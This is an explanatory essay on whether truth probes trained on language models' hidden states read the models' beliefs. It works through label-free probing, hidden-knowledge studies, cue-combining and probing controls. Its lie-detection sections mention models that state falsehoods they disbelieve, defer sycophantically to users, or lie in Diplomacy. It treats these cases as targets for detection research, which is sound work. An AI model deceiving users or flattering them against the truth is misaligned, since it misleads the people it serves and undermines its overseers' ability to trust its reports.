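# Whether a probe more accurate than a language model's own answers can be reading its beliefs

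## Probes, answers and the gap in accuracy between them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that take in text and predict how it continues. While processing a sentence, a model computes long lists of numbers that users don't see. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these lists, and they have trained some of them to detect whether a sentence is true. Given the numbers a model computes while processing "The city of Paris is in France", a truth probe should return "true". On many sets of questions, truth probes are right more often than the answers the model gives when asked.

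When a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, the model may have known the right answer and given a different one, but the probe's advantage can also have other causes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, presented their method as a first step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". But beliefs can be false, so a probe that was right about everything would misreport some of the model's beliefs unless all of them were true. How much of a probe's extra accuracy can come from the model's beliefs, and how much must come from something else?

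### From text to answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that at every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. Each layer adds its contribution to the list it receives, so information builds up from layer to layer.

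A hidden state is the list of numbers a language model computes at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states in this model, or about 1.3 million numbers.

The model predicts the next token from only one of these hidden states, the last layer's at the last position. It multiplies this list of numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. An answer is the text this loop produces after a question.

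When a question allows only YES or NO, two of the scores matter. The margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO. If YES gets 4.1 and NO gets 2.6, the margin is 1.5, which works out at a probability of about 82% for YES against 18% for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words and takes the likelier one, the answer depends on nothing but the sign of the margin, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out. (A model that may write freely can also ramble and produce neither word.)

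The margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so the model's own answer looks a lot like the output of a probe.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a truth probe, a researcher starts with statements that people have marked true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses sentences about which country a city is in, along with sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the hidden state from a chosen layer at the final full stop. Attention only carries information forwards, so that position can draw on the whole sentence.

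Next comes the fitting. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

probability of "true" = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, usually after subtracting the average over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, adjusts w until the statements marked true score high and the ones marked false score low. A score above 0.5 counts as "true". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also uses a simpler method that skips this fitting and sets w to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones.

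The probe never receives the words of the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its job to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The comparison is helpful, but it hides where the probe's training labels come from. People assign them using an atlas or a calculator, without testing what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label that false, but the label doesn't show whether the model treats it as false or has ever encountered Bissau.

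A probe with 4,096 weights is flexible enough to fit the labels of a few hundred statements even if the labels are random, so researchers test it on statements they didn't use to fit it. Harder tests change the subject or the form of the sentence. For example, Marks and Tegmark train probes on one kind of statement, such as statements about the locations of cities, and test them on others, such as statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

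Accuracy is the share of questions on which a verdict is right. Answer accuracy is that share for the model's own answers, and probe accuracy is that share for the probe on the same questions. The surplus is probe accuracy minus answer accuracy.

The other measure is AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model's answers can be no more accurate than guessing even when its AUC is 1. For example, two true statements might have margins of 5 and 4, and two false ones margins of 3 and 2. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES four times and its accuracy is 50%. But both true statements rank above both false ones, so the AUC is 1.

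### A working notion of belief

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly use "belief" for the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that someone who believes a claim tends to act as if it were true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there.

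A modest definition of belief is enough for the argument about probes. A belief is a state that can be true or false and that helps produce what its holder says and does.

A model's beliefs can be false, so a probe that reads them has to match what the model believes even where the model is wrong. If the model sincerely accepts a false statement and the probe labels it "false", the probe has misread the model, even though its label is correct. Beliefs also help produce behaviour, so a pattern in the hidden states that had no influence on any output would be only information stored in the model, not a belief.

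None of this assumes that models have such states. Herrmann and Levinstein, who set further conditions on belief, say they are entirely open to finding that models have nothing that meets them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) starts instead from behaviour, and treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. On that test, the evidence that recent models have beliefs is fairly good. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of how highly capable models respond to differently framed prompts about the same case, though they set aside the question of what belief fundamentally is. If models have no beliefs, no probe reads them, and the probe's surplus accuracy needs some other explanation.

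### One hundred questions

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) calls the two ways of getting an answer querying and probing. In a talk on the paper, Casper gave round figures for the usual result, with the model right about 70% of the time and the probe about 75%.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, while a probe on its hidden states gets 75 right. The probe could easily be reading the model's beliefs. If it reads them perfectly, the model has true beliefs on 75 of the questions, and on at least five it believed the right answer but gave the wrong one. This is plausible, since a model with a habit of saying yes could do so without any intention to mislead.

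The figure of five is a net difference, though. The probe might be right on twelve questions that the model got wrong, and wrong on seven that the model got right. If the probe reads beliefs, then on those seven the model held a false belief but still gave the correct answer. A model biased toward answering yes could do that too, but this explanation is more complicated than the net figure suggests.

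Now suppose the probe gets 95 of the 100 questions right. If it is still a perfect belief reader, the model has only five false beliefs, and at least 25 of its 30 wrong answers went against what it believed. Whether this is plausible depends on the questions and on what the model was doing. If an experimenter had told it to give wrong answers about European capitals, it would be no surprise for 25 answers to contradict its beliefs. If the questions were about the record labels of obscure bands, and nobody had given the model a reason to withhold what it believed, ignorance would much more naturally explain most of the 30 wrong answers. In that case, the probe is getting its extra accuracy from something other than belief.

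A probe that scores 100 misreads any false belief the model holds about the questions. It can therefore be a perfect belief reader only if the model has no such false beliefs and contradicted what it believed in all 30 of its wrong answers. That might be true on very easy questions, but it is hard to believe on difficult ones, because a model that has learned from human writing has had many chances to pick up human mistakes.

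The perfect score also means that these 100 questions cannot show whether the probe reads the model's beliefs or detects truth, because its verdicts all match the answer key. A score of 75 raises a milder form of the same problem. Lu (2026) notes in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that the correctness of an answer usually agrees with the model's own judgement of it, so it is unclear which of the two a successful probe has picked up. Separating them requires conflict cases, which are items on which the model's judgement and the truth differ.

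### Three readings of the surplus

Perhaps the right verdict is present in the model's hidden states but doesn't reach its answer. The probe would then be recovering what *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls hidden knowledge.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the probe works out part of the answer itself. Hidden states contain a lot of information it could use, and *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats a standard warning that a probe can learn the task from its training examples rather than reveal what the hidden states encode.

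Alternatively, the probe may detect truth rather than the model's beliefs. Its training labels record what people know about the world, so it may learn to use whatever in the hidden states best fits those labels, even on questions where the model has a different view or none.

One probe could fit all three descriptions to some degree. Of the 25 extra correct verdicts in the 95 case, some might come from knowledge the model failed to express, some from the probe's own training, and some from information in the model that tracks the truth but isn't a belief.

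### What depends on the answer

Someone who only wants more right answers doesn't need to know whether the probe is reading the model's beliefs. For that purpose, a probe that scores 95 is more useful than a model that scores 70.

Whether a probe reads a model's beliefs matters for detecting lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model that has learned to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. A lie detector might raise an alarm whenever the model's answer differs from the probe's verdict. If the probe gets every question right and the model gets 30 wrong, the alarm goes off on exactly those 30 answers. If the model believed all 30, every alarm is false. The detector would also miss the opposite case, in which a model holds a false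 belief but says the true thing to please its user.

How serious this problem is depends on what we want lie detectors to do. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one of several useful auditing tools, even if they pick up only something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that, with at least 95% probability, it does not believe it has some particular goal. A safety argument could rest on such a claim only if the detector reads belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support claims of this kind.

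The distinction also matters to people who want a model's view on questions that nobody can yet answer. Burns and colleagues set out to do without human labels partly for this reason, since human supervision becomes less effective as models move into more complex domains. Herrmann and Levinstein give "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as an example of a claim too contested to belong in a test set. One could still train a probe on settled questions and apply it to that claim. If the probe reads beliefs, its output is the model's opinion, and is as reliable as the model's judgement in economics. If it detects truth, and still does so outside its training questions, its output settles the question. If it has mostly learned the task from its training examples, its output is an extrapolation from facts about cities and sums, and there is no answer key to check it against.

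## The view that the model knows more than it says

The most hopeful explanation of the probe's extra accuracy is that the model has hidden knowledge. On this view, the probe adds no knowledge of its own and only recovers what the model loses while producing its answer. Researchers have argued for this since 2022, starting with a probe trained without labels showing which answers were correct.

### A probe trained without labels

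With an ordinary probe, one can always suspect that the extra accuracy comes from the labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this by fitting a probe with no labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They write each question out twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They save the hidden state for each version, then subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply read off the last word. Finally, they look for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible across all the questions:

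(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ is the probe's probability that the "yes" version is true, and p₋ is its probability that the "no" version is true. The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the right-hand term is small when the lower of the two is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula contains no information about which version is true. It also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures using whichever of the two labellings scored better.

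Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the label-free probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers shifted the cut-off so that each answer came up equally often. The probe therefore beat the raw answers by about eight points and the balanced ones by four. A conventional probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, and the label-free result can't show where those further 12.5 points come from.

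Burns and colleagues also began prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions, expecting the models to continue answering wrongly. Most models were robust to this, but the balanced answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct. The probe's accuracy didn't fall. UnifiedQA has one part that reads the question and another that writes the answer, and the probe was applied to the first part. When they probed the second part instead, accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. These results are what one would expect if the right verdict forms early and is later lost.

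The cause of the drop is less clear. A series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating mistakes. Without labels, the method may also find something other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once the method has removed the difference between "yes" and "no", it tends to find the most prominent difference that remains.

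### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models write freely. They trained a probe on labeled examples to detect errors from the hidden state at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A model that samples its tokens in proportion to their probabilities can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers collected 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one.

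Letting the probe choose the answer made little difference on trivia questions that the model mostly got right. It helped on questions where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer but sometimes the right one, or varied between the two, and in some of these cases it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

Part of this gain comes from how the comparison is set up. If a model gives the same wrong answer in at least half of its attempts, choosing its most frequent answer fails every time, so no other rule can do worse. But the probe still had to find the right answer among mostly wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the models' training may be responsible, because models learn to predict likely words, which are not always the true ones.

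However, a probe they trained on one task rarely beat the model's output scores on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Burns and colleagues had found good transfer between tasks and suggested that models may have a single general representation of truth, but Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several. This is compatible with the hidden knowledge view, since a model might store its knowledge of films and arithmetic in different forms. But having several representations makes it harder to claim that any one probe reads everything a model believes.

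### Measuring hidden knowledge

A probe that spots errors may only be detecting whether the material is familiar to the model. Gekhman and colleagues designed *Inside-Out* to address this problem, and it remains the most careful case for hidden knowledge.

They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Take a question, a set of plausible answers, and some way of using the model to score each answer. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. Then:

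K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 counts as full knowledge. Every comparison is between two answers to the same question, so a signal that only reflected how familiar the subject was would raise the scores of all the answers together and not change their order.

External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal scores can use anything the model computes along the way. The study uses three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer. The second adjusts that probability for length, because long answers contain more tokens and so are less probable. For the third, called P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability that the model says it is. The study's internal score is the output of a linear probe on the hidden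 state that the model reaches after the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher on an internal score than on every external one.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each has a single right answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to every question, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer to the list if the model had not produced it.

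The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. This figure is relative, so if the best external score put 50% of the pairs in the right order, a 40% lead would mean that the probe got 70% right. The lead ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Some of the knowledge seems to be deeply hidden. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer came up in any wording and the model gave the true one a probability below 1%. The model got all 1,000 attempts wrong on 56% of the questions, so the probe put the true answer first in roughly one in six of those.

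### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One of the questions put to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and its maker is Volvo Buses. But B58 is also the name of an engine made by BMW. The researchers give the scores for six candidate answers, of which "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" count as right:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
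|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

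Gemma is much more likely to say "BMW" than anything else, and it never said "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers proposed "Volvo Buses", Gemma accepted it with a probability of 98%, but it accepted "BMW Group" just as readily. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, which means it orders all eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly.

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores are low. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would reject all six answers, including the correct ones. "Volvo" scores 0.080, only slightly above "BMW Group" at 0.065. The hidden states therefore contain enough information to favour Volvo Buses over its rivals, but this is a weaker finding than that Gemma has a settled, unstated belief about who builds the bus.

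### Keeping new facts out of the probe

This probe did learn from labels, so it might have picked up facts that the model lacks. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned who makes the B58 from its training examples. They also trained it mostly on questions whose answers the model probably knew.

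To find such questions, they had the model answer by taking the most likely token at each step, and kept the questions it got right, using those answers as the "correct" examples. They then sampled more randomly until the model gave a wrong answer to the same question, and used that as the "incorrect" example. The reasoning is that if the model knows who wrote a novel, its hidden states should already reflect which of the two names is right, and the probe only has to learn to find that information. If the model doesn't know, the information isn't there, and the probe can fit the label only by memorising the fact or by using something else.

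Including questions the model doesn't know in the training set might also teach the probe to tell known questions from unknown ones, because the model's right answers come mainly from questions it knows and its wrong answers from questions it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether these problems would have arisen in their experiment. They did find that the probe performed almost as well with half as many training questions, which would be odd if it relied on facts learned from those questions.

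Despite the precautions, the probe could have learned to favour whatever the model was inclined to say, because the correct example was always the answer the model gave when it took the most likely tokens. But such a probe would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom. This probe ranked one first on 9% of questions, which is good evidence that it learned something else.

Because the model answers the training questions correctly, they include almost no cases where its opinion differs from the facts, so the probe could have learned to track either one.

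### What the hidden knowledge is worth in accuracy

A probe can be much better than the model at ranking answers and still improve accuracy only slightly. The three models' average accuracy was 21.2% when they took the most likely token at each step and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers.

Adding the true answer to the list wherever the model failed to produce it makes the gain larger. Even then, the probe picks a right answer only 32.0% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues see the larger gain as a sign of how much better models might do if they could generate what they know. The hidden knowledge this probe can detect accounts for about 11 extra correct answers per 100 on these questions. A probe that got 95 per 100 right would almost certainly be drawing on something else as well.

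### Recognising an answer and producing one

People often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled, and language models show the same pattern. A model only has to choose between yes and no to verify an answer, but to produce one it has to get every token right out of its whole vocabulary.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on sentences stating invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them faded more slowly.

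Anyone who compares a probe only with the answers a model generates will therefore count ordinary recognition as hidden knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, P(True) beat the two scores based on generation in every setting, so asking the model to check an answer closes part of the gap, and most of it for Llama. The 40% is the probe's lead over the best external score, so it is the gap that remains after this check.

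It is uncertain how much of this remainder would survive a better way of asking. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. The probe also learned from 2,000 training questions, while the model judged the proposed answers without seeing any examples. On logic questions, Villuri and colleagues found that most of the probe's advantage was already present in the model's output scores.

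Recognition is also a poor measure of belief. After their models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues retrained them on sentences that gave a different answer, for example a different cure. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. This is understandable, since the new sentences didn't rule out the old answer explicitly. Still, a model that accepts two incompatible answers doesn't have a settled view that a probe could detect.

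### From ranking to belief

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge relative to a scoring method. Gemma's knowledge of who makes the B58 is 2/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 8/8, depending on the score, and no further fact determines which figure is Gemma's own. That is acceptable for a measuring instrument, and Gekhman and colleagues say that other definitions are possible. But a K of 1 on the probe's score only shows that the right ranking can be extracted from the hidden states. A belief must also help produce what the model says and does. Experiments that alter the hidden states can test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

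Defenders can reply that we don't hold people to such a strict standard. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can't say it, but we don't doubt that she knows it. Gekhman and colleagues make this comparison, and add that psychologists distinguish understanding a word from producing it. If failing to produce a word doesn't show that a person is ignorant of it, it is unclear why it should for a model.

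The comparison with a person who can't recall a word is a good reply to anyone who equates knowledge with fluent recall, but it works less well for the part of the gap that only the probe can close. When we suggest words to the person, she recognizes the right one and rejects the wrong ones. Gemma said yes equally to "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The closer human parallel would be someone who couldn't pick out the word even when she heard it, although a brain scan showed a response to it, and most of us would be much less sure that she knew the word.

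A better defence is to show that the model can express the knowledge itself under more favourable conditions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this without a probe in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and checked whether a model could supply each one when given the passage leading up to it. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, supplied 95–98% of them. The researchers then asked ordinary questions about the same facts, in different wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). The same models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts unless they could reason first.

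When the models were allowed to reason, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had supplied in context but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had failed to supply in context. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly produced lucky guesses.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think.", and the share of correct answers on one set of factual questions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must come from the model.

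These experiments are the strongest support for the view that models know more than they say, because they used no probe that could have worked out the answers itself. They also make probes seem less necessary. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only from inside the model.

### Why a model might not say what it knows

"The model knows more than it says" suggests that the model is keeping something back, but there are several ways this could come about.

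The model might be deceiving us. Burns and colleagues gave the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. Such agents might represent the truth internally in order to lie well. But they did not test their method on deliberate lying, and nothing in *Inside-Out* suggests that the models were lying. Llama and Mistral were prompted to try their best, and a model has no obvious reason to conceal who published a record.

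A model might also defer to the user, because training that rewards answers people approve of can teach it to agree with their mistakes. When the user has stated an opinion, this is easy to check by removing the opinion and asking again. The questions in *Inside-Out* contain no opinions, but P(True) does show the model a proposed answer. A general habit of agreeing wouldn't change how the answers rank, but it could bunch their scores near the top. This may partly explain why Gemma gave 98% to both Volvo Buses and BMW Group.

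Imitation is harder to assess, because a model that repeats a common human error might still represent the truth or might have absorbed the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines mistakes that come from strong associations, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. The model's internal states during these mistakes closely resembled those during correct recall. In a Llama model, error-detection methods reached an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these mistakes, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on mistakes with no strong association behind them. There is therefore little sign that the model knew the right answer when it made errors of this kind.

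For the factual questions in these studies, failed retrieval is the most plausible explanation. It fits the findings that reasoning helps and that models can recognise answers they fail to produce, and these questions give models no motive to mislead. Failed retrieval may also be partly fixable. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't reason about factual questions as well as they could by default, and that training can improve their access to stored knowledge.

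Failed retrieval is not lying, though. Someone who gives the wrong name for an actor and remembers the right one a minute later has not lied. A lie detector based on a probe would flag such a mistake by a model as a lie, even if the probe read the model's knowledge perfectly.

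## The view that the probe does the work itself

Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep new facts out of their probe, but a probe can improve on a model without adding any facts. A hidden state may contain several pieces of evidence about whether a statement is true, and a probe trained on correct labels can learn to weigh them better than the model does. The probe would then be right more often than the model even if the model always said what it believed.

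### Why more information never hurts the best classifier

Suppose a model has a belief about each statement, and that we could work out this belief from the hidden state. Call the hidden state h and the belief c(h). Any rule that predicts truth from the belief is also a rule that predicts truth from the whole state, since one can work out c(h) first and then apply the rule. Someone who sees the whole state therefore has every option open to someone who sees only the belief, and possibly some better ones:

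best accuracy from h ≥ best accuracy from c(h)

The two sides are equal only if the rest of the state never contains enough evidence to overrule the belief. The same argument applies to the model's answers, because the margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. The best classifier on that state can't do worse than the answers, and it will do better unless the model already makes the best possible use of the information in the state.

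This result concerns the best possible classifier, and a real probe can be less accurate. A few hundred training examples may not be enough to find the right weights, and a linear probe can't use every kind of pattern. But even if some linear probe reads the model's beliefs perfectly, training on correct labels will move away from that probe whenever other weights fit the labels better.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the same point about information. Processing a sentence cannot add information, so a model's hidden states contain no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. The same applies to truth, which people can check without looking at hidden states. Finding information about truth in a hidden state is therefore unremarkable, and the interesting question is how easy it is to extract.

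Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They see no real difference between a probe that learns a task and a hidden state that encodes the answer. This is good advice for measuring information but bad advice for reading beliefs, because choosing probes for accuracy favors those that give the right answer where the model's belief is false.

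### Three cues and a vote

Imagine a model that judges statements about which label released a band's records. Its hidden state contains three cues, each +1 if it points to "true" and −1 if it points to "false". One might reflect how often the band's and label's names appear together, another whether the label usually releases that kind of music, and the third whether the band and the label come from the same country. Each cue is correct for 70% of the statements, and their mistakes are independent. The model uses only the first cue. It believes what that cue indicates and answers accordingly, so its beliefs and its answers are both 70% accurate.

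A researcher now trains a linear probe on these hidden states, using correct labels. The cues are equally reliable, so the probe learns to give them equal weights, which amounts to taking a majority vote. The majority is right when all three cues are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The probe is right 78.4% of the time. Out of 1,000 statements, the expected numbers are:

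| The model's cue | The other two cues | Statements | Model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | 343 | Right | Right |
| Right | One right | 294 | Right | Right |
| Right | Both wrong | 63 | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Both right | 147 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | One right | 126 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Both wrong | 27 | Wrong | Wrong |

The probe disagrees with the model on 210 statements. It is right about 147 of them and wrong about 63. A lie detector that treated each disagreement as a lie would raise 210 false alarms.

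The gap grows with the number of cues. With 15 cues of the same quality, a majority vote is right 95% of the time, and with 25 it is right about 98% of the time. A model that still relies on only one cue stays at 70%. A probe can therefore get 95% of questions right when the model gets 70%, even if the model has no hidden knowledge.

No state in this model represents the majority verdict. The model does represent the cues, but they could be added up with any weights. The probe learned equal weights because training on the labels favored them. Something similar may partly explain why the conventional probe in Burns and colleagues' study outperformed the label-free one.

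The example depends heavily on the cues making independent mistakes. A model learns its cues from human writing, and a widespread misconception could make many of them wrong at once. If every cue is wrong about the same 10% of statements, a majority vote can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many cues there are. So combining cues could easily explain a probe that is somewhat more accurate than the model, but it would be harder to explain a probe that is always right this way.

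### What the usual controls can catch

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

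A linear probe on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It was hardly any better at tagging but could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

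Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to apply this idea to whole sentences. The control task works because the same words appear in both training and testing. If researchers give random labels to whole statements and then test on new ones, any probe will score about 50%. The three-cue probe would score 50% on random labels and 78.4% on correct ones, so its selectivity would be 28.4 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to show that the hidden state "genuinely encodes the target property". In the three-cue case, the hidden state encodes evidence about the property, but the model never computes the majority verdict.

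Other controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which states would lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The original probes beat these by an average of 0.28 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they were using more than position. Shuffling can't expose cue-combining in the same way, because the cues do carry information about truth, and shuffling the labels destroys that connection too.

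Another common safeguard is to limit a probe's capacity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed. Limiting a probe to weighted sums also stops it from computing more complicated rules, such as "true if exactly one of these two cues is positive". But a majority vote is a weighted sum, so this limit does not rule out the three-cue probe. That probe also needs few training examples, because it has only three weights to learn. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that their probe did almost as well with half as many training questions is therefore evidence against the probe memorising facts, but not against it combining cues.

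Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Belinkov reports that such probes often recover a surprising amount, because even random processing preserves much of the information in the input. If a truth probe did equally well on an untrained network, its success would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. The three-cue probe would pass this test as well, because an untrained network has learned nothing about bands and labels and so has no cues to combine. The comparison can show that training put the evidence into the hidden states, but not that the model weighs it as the probe does.

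The remaining worry is that the wording of the statements gives the labels away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked the datasets of Marks and Tegmark by training classifiers on short sequences of characters and words. On most of the datasets, these text-only classifiers were close to chance. On two datasets that compare numbers, however, they were right 97–99% of the time, so a probe that does well there shows little. (Answers can give themselves away too: in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), six surface features, such as length and hedging, were enough for 68.9% accuracy on a well-known test of truthfulness.)

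Garg then tested a change of subject. Text-only classifiers trained on the number comparisons were right 49% of the time on statements about Spanish words, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97%. This is good evidence that those probes use something the model has computed, beyond the wording. But a probe that combines several things the model has computed could produce the same result.

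Villuri and colleagues report a case where both the wording and the model seem to contribute to a probe's accuracy. Their smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 questions in a balanced logic set, so it was right exactly half the time, while a probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and rose through the middle of the network, which suggests that the model was computing something relevant to the answer. But in a related comparison, a probe given only the proposed answer still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full version.

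### What happens when a statement contains "not"

A probe that reads the model's view of "The earth orbits the sun" should also be able to read its view of "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 60 layers, using simple statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements and inventions. The probes did well on scientific facts, a subject they had not seen in training. They did much worse on negated versions of those facts:

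| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

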